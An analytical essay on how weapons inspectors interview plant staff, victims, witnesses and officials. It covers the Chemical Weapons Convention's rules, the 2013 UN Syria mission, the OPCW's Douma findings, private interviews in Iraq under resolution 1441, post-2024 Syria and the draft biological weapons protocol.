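The state that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, if the inspected state agrees. The observer can advise the inspectors, who need not follow the advice. The written request can be vague, and the workshop expected the observer to supply the details that let inspectors ask probing questions. But the observer does not share the inspectors' duty to protect secrets, so the inspected state has good reason to keep him out of interviews. In the scenario, the mandate instructed the team to request that he be allowed to watch its discussions with officials, which suggests that the drafter did not assume he could attend.

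Shutting the observer out completely can create problems for the hosts. In a British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of things to find out, but the hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

Managed access gives the state a more formal way to protect secrets. Under Part X, the state may cover equipment, restrict sample analysis to a yes-or-no result for listed chemicals, or let inspectors pick a few buildings at random. It must still make a reasonable effort to show that it complies. Tucker's participants noted that the state can use a particular technique only if the team agrees, but they thought the process offered inspectors few benefits.

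These techniques suit objects and rooms better than people. American officials thought that a state could also negotiate limits on interviews, and the closest equivalent would be to limit the subjects discussed. A chemist might agree to say whether her laboratory had handled a Schedule 1 chemical but not what it was developing. The workshop heard a complaint that when software reduces a sample result to yes or no, the analyst cannot tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working. An interview limited in this way has the same weakness, because an inspector needs the details to judge whether an answer is true.

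### What the trial inspections found

No real challenge inspection has taken place, so the best evidence comes from trial inspections. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all held them, some with OPCW staff taking part. One in the United States was completed in 2001, according to the OPCW's news archive. Tucker notes that the trial teams had only about ten inspectors, whereas the workshop assumed 30 for a large chemical complex.

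John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented his government's lessons to the workshop, including some about answering questions. He advised hosts who did not know an answer to find it and then provide it, rather than guess. He also advised them not to seem too eager, because inspectors in the trials became suspicious when a site was very helpful and felt that their hosts were leading them. Inspectors, he said, should look for evidence to corroborate what hosts told them and remember that face-to-face impressions matter. The advice is based on experience, but Walker listed it without giving the number of exercises behind it or describing what particular interviewees said.

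Workshop participants expected the team leader to ask for an organisation chart on arrival and choose plant, laboratory and operating managers from it. Two groups of inspectors would then hold interviews in parallel while others took samples, because they would have only 84 hours. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat preferred not to provide questions in advance, and inspectors would ask prepared questions first, then unscripted ones. Participants also doubted that a formal interview was necessarily the best way to obtain information, because the stakes make people cautious and they may say more in an informal setting.

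If they were right, the American draft rules out the more promising approach, because it forbids direct conversation outside the interview and lets the state ask for the questions in advance. That draft covers routine inspections, where there may be less to find out. But a challenge inspection at a declared site follows the boundaries in the existing facility agreement, so a state might try to apply the agreement's interview rules too, though nobody has had occasion to test this.

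Language was a more basic problem. In a Brazilian exercise, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75 per cent of what they heard. The workshop participants agreed that teams should not depend entirely on the inspected state's interpreters. But the OPCW had few skilled interpreters of its own, and adding an outsider to the team required a lengthy approval process. The participants suggested sending audio files to contract translators elsewhere. Interviews would then have to be recorded, and a team with 84 hours would need the translation back in time to ask the next question.

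## Interviews of victims and witnesses after an alleged chemical attack

Survivors of a gas attack, the neighbours who rescued them and the doctors who treated them can tell inspectors the most about it. Because these people may not work at a chemical plant, Part XI of the Verification Annex, which covers investigations of alleged use, has its own interview rule. The two main inquiries into attacks in Syria questioned the same kinds of people, but relied more on agreements with the Syrian government than on Part XI.

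### Whom inspectors may question

Part XI, paragraph 21 of the OPCW's text of the treaty gives the inspection team the right to "interview and examine" anyone whom the alleged attack may have affected. The team may also interview eyewitnesses, medical personnel and other people who treated victims or came into contact with them. Inspectors may see any available medical histories and take part in autopsies.

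Paragraph 46 defines interviewees by where they work, while paragraph 21 defines them by their connection to the attack. A farmer, a soldier or a refugee can qualify, and because the text covers people who "may have been affected", nobody has to prove an injury first. But the list does not obviously include the gunner who fired the shell from several kilometres away, or the officer who gave the order. (Inspectors questioned Syrian officials and weapons scientists under other arrangements.)

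Paragraph 21 lets inspectors examine people as well as interview them, while paragraph 46 provides only for interviews. A doctor on the team can check a survivor's pupils, and paragraphs 16 and 17 allow the team to collect blood, urine and tissue. One person can provide both an account and medical evidence to check it against. Paragraph 21 does not require that person's consent for either.

Paragraph 21 also lacks protections for the state. It has no attendance rule, no right to object to irrelevant questions and no procedure for written questions. The team may enter hospitals and refugee camps after consulting the state. Part II applies the relevance objection to questions "posed to the facility personnel", so an official who tried to stop a question to a nurse in a refugee camp would probably have no treaty right to do so.

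Witnesses' accounts are less confidential than interviews in a routine inspection. The report on a routine inspection is confidential, but the Director-General sends reports on alleged use to every member state, and these reports must include supporting evidence "such as the records of interviews". Part XI does not require the team to remove names, so a witness's name and account could reach the government he accuses.

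### Whether the state may still attend

Paragraph 21 has no rule on whether officials may attend an interview with a victim. Under paragraph 66, the answer depends on whether this omission counts as a difference from the general rules.

On one reading, Part XI does not remove the state's usual rights to send escorts and to observe "all verification activities". Part XI describes its own contents as "additional provisions", which suggests that they supplement the general rules. An official could then sit beside a hospital bed while a patient described the attack.

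The other reading is based on the drafters' including an attendance condition in paragraph 46 but not in paragraph 21. Under the American officials' broad view of paragraph 66, a separate interview rule for a different group of people arguably displaces the general rules. This reading also fits the situation better, because the state may itself be the suspect, and a survivor is unlikely to accuse the army in front of its officers.

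The attendance condition in paragraph 46 probably does not apply, since it concerns facility personnel. The state's right to observe is harder to set aside, because the word "all" is broad and nothing in Part XI withdraws the right. If so, inspectors can interview a victim when no official turns up, but a state that insists on watching has a reasonable textual case. The inspectors' best reply is that paragraph 41 forbids escorts to hinder them, and an official whose presence silences a witness is plainly doing so. They might also offer to let officials watch from out of earshot, since observing an interview need not mean hearing it.

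Interviewing people abroad avoids most of this argument. Under paragraph 19, the Director-General can arrange for the team to work in a neighbouring member state. The right to an escort applies on the territory of the inspected state or the host state, and a neighbour sheltering refugees has little reason to admit officials from the government they fled. Investigators of alleged attacks in Syria interviewed people in neighbouring countries, though mainly because they could not reach the sites.

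### The UN mission of 2013

In March 2013, before Syria had joined the CWC, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a mission to investigate alleged attacks there. According to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), which contains the mission's final report, he acted under General Assembly resolution 42/37 C, which the Security Council had endorsed. The OPCW and the World Health Organization supplied experts. Paragraph 27 of Part XI provides for the OPCW to help the UN when a case involves a state outside the treaty, but this did not give the mission a right to interview anyone in Syria. The mission needed the government's agreement, which the UN and Syria settled in an exchange of letters on 13 and 14 August.

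The mission arrived in Damascus on 18 August to investigate earlier allegations. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside the city that the opposition partly controlled. The mission entered under a daily five-hour ceasefire, which the government and the other parties had accepted separately. It spent two hours in one suburb and five and a half in two others, according to its report on Ghouta (United Nations, 2013). A sniper fired on the convoy on the first day.

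With so little time, the team set its selection criteria in advance. It wanted survivors who had moderate to severe symptoms or could give a clear and detailed history of the attack, and it asked them to come to a local hospital on the day of the visit. It requested 80 survivors and chose 36 for its medical experts to examine. It also questioned health workers and first responders, including nine nurses and seven doctors, and collected more than fifty statements in all.

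These criteria suited the mission's purpose of establishing whether anyone had used chemical weapons. They would be a poor basis for estimating how many people the attack had affected, because the team had sought out the worst cases. The mission also chose from a group of 80 that people in the affected area had assembled. Its main safeguard against rehearsed accounts was the medical examinations and blood tests, and the United Nations reported that the samples confirmed sarin exposure in almost all the survivors it assessed.

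The mission recorded every interview and gave each survivor a number. It kept the list of names separately and securely, which protected witnesses better than Part XI requires.

### Witnesses supplied by the government

The government had more control over who spoke to the mission about its own allegations. Syria claimed that rebels had fired a chemical rocket at Khan Al Asal, near Aleppo, on 19 March. The mission judged the place too dangerous to visit, so the government brought survivors and rescuers to Damascus, where the mission interviewed them at the Sheraton Hotel on 21 and 22 August. The mission did not specify in its account who else was in the room.

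Before arriving, the team had asked the government for the names of survivors, witnesses, first responders and medical staff. The reply listed 124 victims, 12 first responders, and 41 doctors and 7 nurses who had treated the casualties. The mission then interviewed three survivors, who had all fallen ill while helping others. It also met emergency doctors from the health ministry, but the government made none of the treating doctors available. The gap between the people listed and the people the mission met was at least visible, because the mission had asked for names first and published how many it received.

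The mission considered testimony even when a government had arranged it. It concluded that the Khan Al Asal interviews and hospital records together supported the allegation of chemical weapons use, but it could not independently verify the release.

The mission's findings on Bahhariyeh were less favourable to the government. Syria reported that soldiers there had inhaled poison gas on 22 August. The mission interviewed four of the 14 patients, who described blue smoke, breathing trouble and sore eyes, and three doctors, whose accounts broadly matched the patients'. The government also handed over 16 blood samples that hospital staff had taken, supposedly from different patients, but DNA tests showed that they came from only eight or nine people. The mission took four samples of its own, and all 20 tested negative for sarin. A fragment the government presented resembled part of a riot-control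 grenade.

The duplicated samples could have come from fraud or from a badly run hospital laboratory, and the mission did not decide which. The soldiers may well have described a real irritant gas.

### Testing accounts against samples

The mission used interviews as part of what it called an epidemiological investigation. Team members asked people where they had been, what they had noticed and what symptoms they had, and compared the answers with medical records. They checked whether a biological link between exposure and illness was plausible, whether the order and timing of events fit, and whether there was another likely explanation. This method works best when many people fall ill at once, as at Ghouta and Khan Al Asal, because it is harder to fabricate a pattern across six hospitals than a single soldier's account.

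The mission required a chain of custody, a record of everyone who had handled a sample, for physical evidence from governments. It could not verify this record for soil that Russian investigators had collected at Khan Al Asal, so it did not rely on their finding of sarin. For blood samples, DNA could partly substitute for the record by showing whose blood it was. For example, the team could match blood that a hospital had taken in August to a man it interviewed in September.

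| Incident in 2013 | Source of witnesses | Laboratory results | Mission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August | Survivors and medical staff in the affected suburbs | Sarin in rockets, surroundings, blood and urine | Clear and convincing evidence of use |
| Khan Al Asal, 19 March | Government | No positive samples of the mission's own | Credible supporting information, but no independent verification |
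| Jobar, 24 August | Government | Four government samples positive, and one of the mission's four | Probable use |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | Doctors and an opposition source, in Turkey | Traces of sarin in a dead woman's organs | Evidence suggests use |
| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Government | Five government samples positive, the mission's own negative | Evidence suggests use |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Government | All 20 samples negative | Could not corroborate |

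At Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya, the DNA in the government's samples matched soldiers the mission had interviewed, and their blood contained signs of sarin, so government witnesses were sometimes right. But the mission could not link the poisoning to either site, because officials had moved the munition remnants at Jobar and the team never reached Ashrafiah Sahnaya.

The Saraqueb case, in which witnesses claimed that a helicopter had dropped improvised munitions, shows the value of interviews in a third country. The mission interviewed Syrian and Turkish doctors in Turkey, but no survivors. A doctor at the Saraqueb hospital described a 52-year-old woman who arrived unconscious and foaming at the mouth. The doctor who examined the surviving patients and relatives in Turkey saw no symptoms that suggested toxic chemicals. The woman died before reaching the Turkish hospital, and the mission observed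 her autopsy. One laboratory found traces of sarin in all 12 kinds of tissue, and a second found them in eight. These results established that she had been exposed to sarin, but the mission's only account of the munitions came from an opposition source, and it could not confirm that account.

The strength of the conclusion did not always depend on physical evidence. The mission had no positive samples from Khan Al Asal that it could authenticate, yet its finding there reads as firmer than the one at Saraqueb, where the laboratories found sarin. At Khan Al Asal, the size of the outbreak, the records from several hospitals and the absence of any party's denial of chemical use partly made up for the missing physical evidence.

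### Douma and the disputed interviews

The OPCW created its Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in 2014, after Syria had joined the treaty. The mission's best-known case is the alleged attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The mandates for that investigation referred to diplomatic notes that the Technical Secretariat and Syria exchanged on 10 April, according to OPCW (2020), a redacted interim report hosted by the investigative website Bellingcat. Part XI covers investigations that begin under Articles IX or X of the treaty, so this one seems to have rested on Syria's agreement to a particular visit. If so, paragraph 21 served as a model for the interviews but did not give inspectors the right to hold them.

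One team had assembled in Damascus by 15 April, and a second left for a neighbouring country the next day. Between them, the teams could interview residents still living under the government and people who had left. The New Arab's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma in 2018* reports that inspectors did not enter Douma until several weeks after the attack, and that they took more than 100 samples from about seven sites.

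The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission published its 106-page final report on Douma on 1 March 2019, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The OPCW's announcement, reprinted in Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019), describes how the team weighed witness testimony alongside environmental and biomedical samples, toxicology and ballistics. The mission had no authority to assign blame.

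Russia rejected the report and claimed that Syrian rescue volunteers, the White Helmets, had staged the incident. In a published statement to the Executive Council, Syria objected to the Fact-Finding Mission's methods in general. It said it had pointed out flaws many times without any improvement, and that these flaws had damaged the credibility of the mission's reports. Both governments also sent written comments on the Douma report, Syria on 11 March and Russia on 26 April. The Technical Secretariat treated the comments as technical questions and replied to each government separately in OPCW (2019).

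Private critics made more specific complaints about the interviews. The Courage Foundation, a group that supports whistleblowers, convened a panel whose *Analytical Points* (2019) claims that witnesses gave two opposing accounts and that the report based its conclusions only on the one that supported a chemical attack. The panel also objected that inspectors had interviewed twice as many people in the neighbouring country, which the report calls Country X, as in Damascus. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* says that the team held new interviews in October 2018, six months after the first round, and did not explain why or how it had found the witnesses. It also criticises the report for merging all the testimony into one account without analysing the discrepancies.

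The complaint about unequal numbers is the weakest of these. Investigators have no reason to interview equal numbers from each side, because the size of a group does not make its accounts more or less reliable. Witnesses in both places were also under pressure. Those in Damascus spoke under the control of a government that many countries blamed for the attack, while those abroad may have had reasons to want the government blamed.

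The complaints about selection and merging are more serious, if they are accurate. Readers who do not know how a team found its witnesses cannot judge whether somebody screened them first, and a merged account hides any contradictions between witnesses. In 2013 the UN mission published its selection criteria, the number of survivors it asked for and the share reporting each symptom. The Part XI rule on reports would also have helped, because it requires investigators to trace the stages of their work and include supporting evidence such as interview records. Publishing those records would have put witnesses at risk unless the OPCW had removed everything that could identify them, which in a town the size of Douma could have meant removing most of their accounts.

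The public argument soon moved from witnesses to gas cylinders. In May 2019 an internal engineering assessment of two cylinders from Douma appeared online, and the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) covers the leak. United Nations (2020) summarises an informal Security Council meeting on the Douma report that Russia convened in January 2020. A later OPCW team, which did have the authority to assign blame, found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that Syria had carried out the attack. Robinson still disputes that finding in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*.

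## Private access to officials and scientists in Iraq and Syria

The UN Security Council has twice given weapons inspectors a stronger right to question people than the CWC does. From 2002, inspectors in Iraq could interview people without Iraqi officials present. From 2013, the OPCW could ask to see anyone important to its work in Syria, although the Council did not specify who else could attend the interviews.

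### The Iraq mandate

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq, in Resolution 1441, to readmit them and to allow "private access to all officials and other persons" they wanted to interview. The order covered UNMOVIC, which dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dealt with nuclear weapons.

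Paragraph 5 of the resolution let the inspectors choose where and how to hold interviews and gave them sole discretion over whether Iraqi observers could attend. They could also interview people abroad and help their family members leave Iraq, presumably so that the government could not punish relatives for what someone had told the inspectors.

Unlike the CWC's general clause, paragraph 5 of Resolution 1441 covered chemists whom the state had transferred, and it gave Iraq no right to object to questions as irrelevant. The Arms Control Association noted in *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) that the mandate was stronger than those in earlier resolutions. Iraq accepted the resolution on 13 November 2002.

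Iraq also faced harsher consequences than a critical note in an inspection report. The UN Security Council decided that false statements in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further "material breach" of its obligations, and the United States was openly preparing for war. But the duty to provide access fell on Iraq, and paragraph 5 did not cover a scientist who personally declined an interview, so the government could always claim that it had offered access and the scientist did not want to talk.

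UNMOVIC needed interviews because Iraq's documents had resolved so little. On 7 December 2002, Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), its experts found little significant new information on banned weapons in the declaration and considered the biological part a reorganised version of a 1997 declaration. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed many weapons on its own in the summer of 1991. To confirm such claims, UNMOVIC wanted documents, physical remains or testimony from people who had taken part.

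It also asked for the names of everyone who had worked on certain parts of the weapons programmes. The list Iraq supplied at the end of December omitted people it had named in an earlier declaration. Iraq later added names to the missile list, and in February it supplied lists of those involved in the 1991 destruction. The inspectors had the right to interview anyone they chose, but they still depended on Iraq to identify the candidates.

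### Who agreed to speak alone

By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections without notice, and Iraq had almost always let the teams in promptly. UNMOVIC had far less success gaining private access to officials and scientists. The table draws on UNMOVIC's twelfth report, two joint press statements with the IAEA (2003), and the total in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

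| Period | Private interviews requested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 January 2003 | 16 | None took place |
| Up to 28 February | 28 | Everyone declined at first, then three changed their minds |
| From 28 February to a date in March | At least 14 | Nine took place, and five failed over the interviewee's conditions |
| January to March in total | 54 | 14 took place |

None of these counts separates chemical and biological specialists from missile engineers. But half of UNMOVIC's inspections dealt with chemical or biological weapons, so many of the 54 probably worked in those fields.

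Several of the people who refused UNMOVIC's interviews came to the appointment and then set a condition. In late January one man arrived at a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness, and the next person UNMOVIC invited made the same demand. In February a biological scientist objected to the place and manner of the interview and a missile expert objected to the manner, according to UN News' *As UN inspections continue, proposed interviews with 2 more Iraqis fall through* (2003). In March a chemical researcher wanted the interview tape-recorded. It did not go ahead either, and the joint statement on the IAEA website lists it as the fifth since 28 February to fail in this way.

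VEREX had warned that a recording device might make people less willing to talk, yet the chemical researcher would not talk without one. A tape or a witness may have protected the person being interviewed. Someone who spends hours alone with inspectors cannot prove afterwards that he kept quiet, but a recording would show his superiors exactly what he said. It would also give the government everything a private interview was meant to keep from it. Inspectors could not tell whether a man who asked for a tape was frightened or following orders, and he may well have been both.

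Iraq's conduct suggests that these refusals were not purely personal. At talks in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, it promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Just before the next talks, on 8 and 9 February, it told UNMOVIC that three people who had declined were now willing. If the government could get people to agree in time for a meeting, it could probably have got them to refuse as well. Most of the interviews in the final total took place in March, when war was close, and they are open to the same doubt, because someone whose government has told him to attend may also know what it wants him to say.

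Private interviews were an exception in Iraq, where Iraqi officials known as minders travelled with the inspection teams. Iraq had raised the transport of minders into the no-fly zones as a problem, and UNMOVIC could move more freely there only after the two sides resolved it. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, described this to the Security Council on 14 February 2003 in *Report by Hans Blix*.

If UNMOVIC had accepted the tape recorder, it would have had a specialist's answers on record to check against documents later. But other interviewees would probably have demanded the same, and the government could have heard every interview. UNMOVIC held to its terms, which protected the principle of private interviews but lost the testimony. Whether that was the right choice depends on how useful the answers would have been, since they might have been rehearsed.

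To ease interviewees' fear, the resolution provided for taking them out of the country. At the end of February UNMOVIC was still working out how to do so. Its inspections ended on 17 March and its international staff left the next day (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). More time might not have helped much. A scientist would have had to leave home, perhaps for good, and decide which relatives to take. Agreeing to go would also have signalled to the government that he had something to tell.

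### What the inspectors learned in Iraq

Little about the content of the private interviews became public. In UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward*, a UN spokesman describes two sessions held without an Iraqi witness, one of about four hours with a senior scientist and one of about two and a half hours with a missile expert, but says only that they covered relevant issues. UNMOVIC's twelfth report, which came out before most of the interviews, attributes no discovery to them.

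Excavation produced clearer results. In February Iraq dug up two complete aerial bombs, along with what it described as the remains of 118 more, at a site where it claimed to have destroyed bombs filled with biological agents. Laboratories found anthrax DNA in liquid from two bombs excavated there, according to UNMOVIC's fifteenth quarterly report (2003). This supported Iraq's account of what it had buried at the site, but it could not establish how much anthrax Iraq had made. To determine that, the inspectors still needed records or interviews with the people who had run the fermenters.

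In June 2003, after the invasion, Blix told the Security Council that witnesses "should no longer be inhibited to reveal what they know" (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). He evidently thought the old government had kept people quiet. UNMOVIC never had the chance to test this, because the United States and its allies ran the search after the war. Their Iraq Survey Group gave UNMOVIC only a public statement about its interim findings (UN News, *Iraq*).

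The Survey Group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. The people who had refused to speak alone therefore had no hidden stocks to reveal, though they may have known other things about past programmes. Blix had cautioned against assuming that weapons existed merely because Iraq could not account for them. A refused interview is similarly weak evidence of concealment, because people with nothing to hide also refuse when everyone is afraid of the government.

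### Syria and resolution 2118

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013 under Russian and American pressure, to avoid air strikes (Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). Joining alone would have bound Syria only to the treaty's ordinary interview rules, but paragraph 7 of resolution 2118 (UN Security Council, 2013) also required it to allow "immediate and unfettered access to individuals" whom the OPCW had grounds to consider important to its mandate.

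Like the Iraq mandate, the Syria mandate covered people beyond a facility's staff, so inspectors could ask to interview a retired chemist or an official in Damascus. Syria also had to accept the personnel the OPCW designated, which seems to remove the usual right to reject inspectors.

The paragraph on Syria does not include the word "private". In the Iraq resolution the Council listed "private" separately from "unrestricted", which suggests it saw a difference between them. On that reading, Syrian officials could still sit in on interviews, and the CWC's attendance rule would still apply to facility staff. The OPCW could reply that access is not "unfettered" when a general sits beside the interviewee. Because the OPCW needed "grounds" for seeking access to someone, Syria could also ask what the grounds were before producing anyone.

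Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other states destroyed all of those removed from the country in 2014. From that year the OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team tried to resolve gaps in the declaration, partly by questioning people who had worked in the programme. The Director-General reports the results by the number of disputed issues, not interviews. According to his report for May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026), the Technical Secretariat has raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

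The OPCW had few ways to enforce cooperation. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021, more than seven years after resolution 2118, the treaty's members suspended several of Syria's rights.

It is difficult to say how much the presence of officials at interviews contributed to this failure. A government that hid munitions would also have hidden documents and chosen its staff for their loyalty. An expert questioned alone in Damascus in 2016 would still have lived under that government's police and might have feared punishment for speaking openly.

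### Former staff since December 2024

The OPCW has had much better access in Syria since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Its teams went there in March and April 2025, partly to plan site visits and interviews with people who knew the programme. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that on both trips the new authorities had given "unfettered access", including to sites and people, as UN Press' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports. In June 2025 the OPCW's Office of Special Missions took over the Declaration Assessment Team's work.

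By May 2026 OPCW teams had visited more than 20 places, taken 19 samples and held several rounds of interviews with former weapons experts. According to the OPCW's March report, *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the experts provided additional information supporting its earlier conclusion that Assad's government had not declared its whole programme. The report understandably does not identify the experts or reproduce their accounts, so outsiders cannot judge how detailed the accounts were.

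The interviews have also helped the OPCW identify sites that Syria may have to declare. Besides the 26 sites that Syria declared, more than 100 others may have had some part in the programme. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that Syria might have to declare at least two of the places visited in 2025, according to UN Press' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. By May the OPCW had concluded from interviews, samples and documents that the number was at least four.

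OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of the security situation in the region, and returned only after it improved. The separate inquiries into alleged attacks had to postpone their interviews and field visits from late February to June. Physical evidence has also gone missing under the new government, including 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a place near Aleppo. The Syrian army opened an investigation into their disappearance.

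In May 2026 the OPCW found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites in northern coastal and central Syria. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told Reuters that searches had turned up more than 70 munitions, raw ingredients for sarin, and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used to make it (*Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered, Syrian official says*, The Straits Times).

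In June, Syria submitted three amendments to its declaration, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said they added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs.

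Interviews probably contributed to these discoveries, but the OPCW has not traced any particular find to something an expert told it. It also had documents to work from. Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes of them in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. For example, a former engineer may have identified a warehouse, or inspectors may have found it in a delivery log and needed the engineer only to explain the abbreviations.

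Seven issues had been resolved when Nakamitsu briefed the Council in 2025, and Defence24 still reported seven in September 2026. Former staff can tell inspectors where to look, but the OPCW then has to reach the site, sample what it finds and work out what is missing. Some sites are behind minefields. The interviews have also confirmed that the programme was larger than Syria declared, so the OPCW has more to verify.

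### Fear outside the room

The two cases are hard to compare. In Iraq, inspectors could exclude officials, but the government that people feared was still in power. Most people refused to speak alone, and there is no public record that those who agreed revealed much. In Syria after 2024, the government people had feared was gone, and the experts talked. The OPCW has not disclosed whether officials of the new government attended the interviews. It describes its visits as joint work with Syrian counterparts, in full coordination with the authorities, so some officials may have been present.

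If officials were present, the experts gave useful information in front of them. If not, private interviews began at the same time as a new government took over, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. In neither case did inspectors question the same people first with officials present and then without, a comparison that would settle whether privacy matters. On the available evidence, who governs the country afterwards seems to matter more than whether officials attend the interview.

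Experience in Iraq and Assad's Syria is weaker evidence against private interviews than it appears, because both were extreme cases. Both governments could imprison or kill someone who talked, even if no official was in the room. At a chemical plant in a country with independent courts, an engineer is more likely to worry about annoying her manager or damaging her career. Those fears depend much more on who hears the answer, so privacy could make a larger difference. The CWC has produced no evidence on this point, because its rule that government representatives attend interviews also applies at ordinary plants.

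Neither mandate came from ordinary treaty bargaining either. Iraq had lost a war in 1991 and accepted resolution 1441 with another war approaching. Syria was fighting a civil war and facing air strikes. Neither country was in a position to make the usual case for having its own officials attend interviews. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who voted to deny Iraq its observers, had all joined the CWC and kept the right to have their own officials present. The two resolutions therefore show what terms powerful states will impose on others, but give little reason to think those states would accept the same terms themselves.

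Witnesses may also fear prosecution after a change of government. By May 2026 Syria was holding 18 suspects over the chemical weapons programme, including senior military, political and technical officials, and it plans to try them before a specialised court. A former chemist who explains his work to the OPCW may incriminate himself. He also has reasons to exaggerate what his superiors ordered, or to repeat the new authorities' account of the old ones. Inspectors can check his claims about a site by digging there, but they have much less evidence for checking his claims about who gave an order.

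The OPCW also preserves evidence for possible transfer to a UN body that helps to prosecute serious crimes committed in Syria. In doing so, it protects information that could identify witnesses, in line with their informed consent. Part II of the CWC's annex gives interviewees no such say. But this protection covers only what the OPCW passes on, so it would do little for someone whose own government had arranged the interview. The OPCW also cannot promise immunity in Syrian courts, and the people who know most about how Syria made its weapons are among the most likely to be prosecuted there.

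## Interviews of laboratory staff in the draft biological weapons protocol

The governments in the Ad Hoc Group were writing interview rules for their own laboratories, unlike the Security Council in 2002 and 2013. They started from paragraph 46 of the CWC and changed nearly every sentence, mostly in favour of the inspected state, which the draft calls the receiving State Party. One change would have given employees a say that they do not have under the CWC.

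### India's proposal and VEREX's doubts

Early proposals went much further. In April 1992, at the first VEREX meeting, India submitted a paper proposing that inspectors could arrive unannounced at any site, declared or not, see all of it, and interview "any of the workers in the establishment". They could report that the state complied, complied incompletely or did not comply, or that the replies they received were inconsistent or ambiguous. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson 1997), a University of Bradford briefing paper, reproduces the passage, which contains no rule on who attends interviews and no right to object to a question.

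VEREX had a purely technical mandate, so it did not choose between schemes like this one. It judged each measure against six criteria, including the quality of the information, the ability to tell permitted work from prohibited work, and the effect on research and commercial secrets. Interviews received their "low" rating on another criterion, the ability to resolve ambiguities about compliance.

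The experts thought interviews would be useful only in combination with other measures. Pearson quotes a summary that describes auditing, the examination of a site's records, as reinforcing interviews, visual inspection, sampling and medical examination, so that inspectors could learn what normal activity looked like and judge whether everything fitted together. If a technician said her laboratory grew a few litres of bacteria a week, for example, but purchase records showed enough growth medium for thousands, inspectors could investigate the discrepancy, which neither source would have revealed alone.

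According to another VEREX summary, on visual inspection, national authorities already visit biological plants regularly to check manufacturing standards and biosafety. This probably helps with interviews, since vaccine workers may have more practice explaining their work to outsiders than workers at a solvent plant. But a medicines inspector works for the employee's own government and checks whether the product is safe, whereas a foreign investigator would be trying to find out whether that government had broken a treaty.

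Trials at biological sites provide little evidence about interviewing. VEREX's reported findings from the two practice inspections concerned commercial secrets, and because both hosts were willing, neither exercise tested what happens when an employee is afraid. The trial challenge inspections for the CWC are a better guide because they at least produced advice on how hosts should answer.

VEREX also left open whether inspectors would come routinely or only when another state suspected a breach. Governments first considered the political side at the 1994 BWC Special Conference. The Ad Hoc Group then separated investigations of suspected breaches from visits, which would check declarations and offer help. The interview clause applies to facility investigations, in which a team goes to a suspected site.

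### The clause of February 2000

In the rolling text that the BWC Ad Hoc Group issued in February 2000, the interview clause takes up paragraphs 34 to 36 of the section on facility investigations. Only the words on consent are in square brackets, which marked text not yet agreed. The neighbouring paragraphs on records, medical data and samples contain many brackets. Delegations had therefore almost agreed on how investigators could interview staff, but were still arguing about whether investigators could read staff files.

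| Point | CWC, paragraph 46 | Draft protocol, February 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the power | Inspectors "shall have the right to" interview | The team "may" interview |
| Interviewees | Any facility personnel | Any relevant personnel of the facility |
| Employee's consent | No rule | Explicit consent, in brackets |
| Who attends | Representatives of the state | Representatives of the state, possibly including a legal adviser or a senior member of the facility's staff |
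| Limit on requests | What the inspection needs | What the investigation mandate needs |
| State's duty to supply that information | Yes | None in the clause |
| Grounds for objecting to a question | Irrelevance | Irrelevance, national security or commercial secrets |
| Disputed question | Goes to the state in writing once the team leader has stated its relevance | The team leader may submit it in writing, with an explanation of its relevance |
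| Refusals | The team may note any refusal | The team may note any refusal by the state |
| Timing | No rule | Advance notice, and no undue hindrance to the facility's work |

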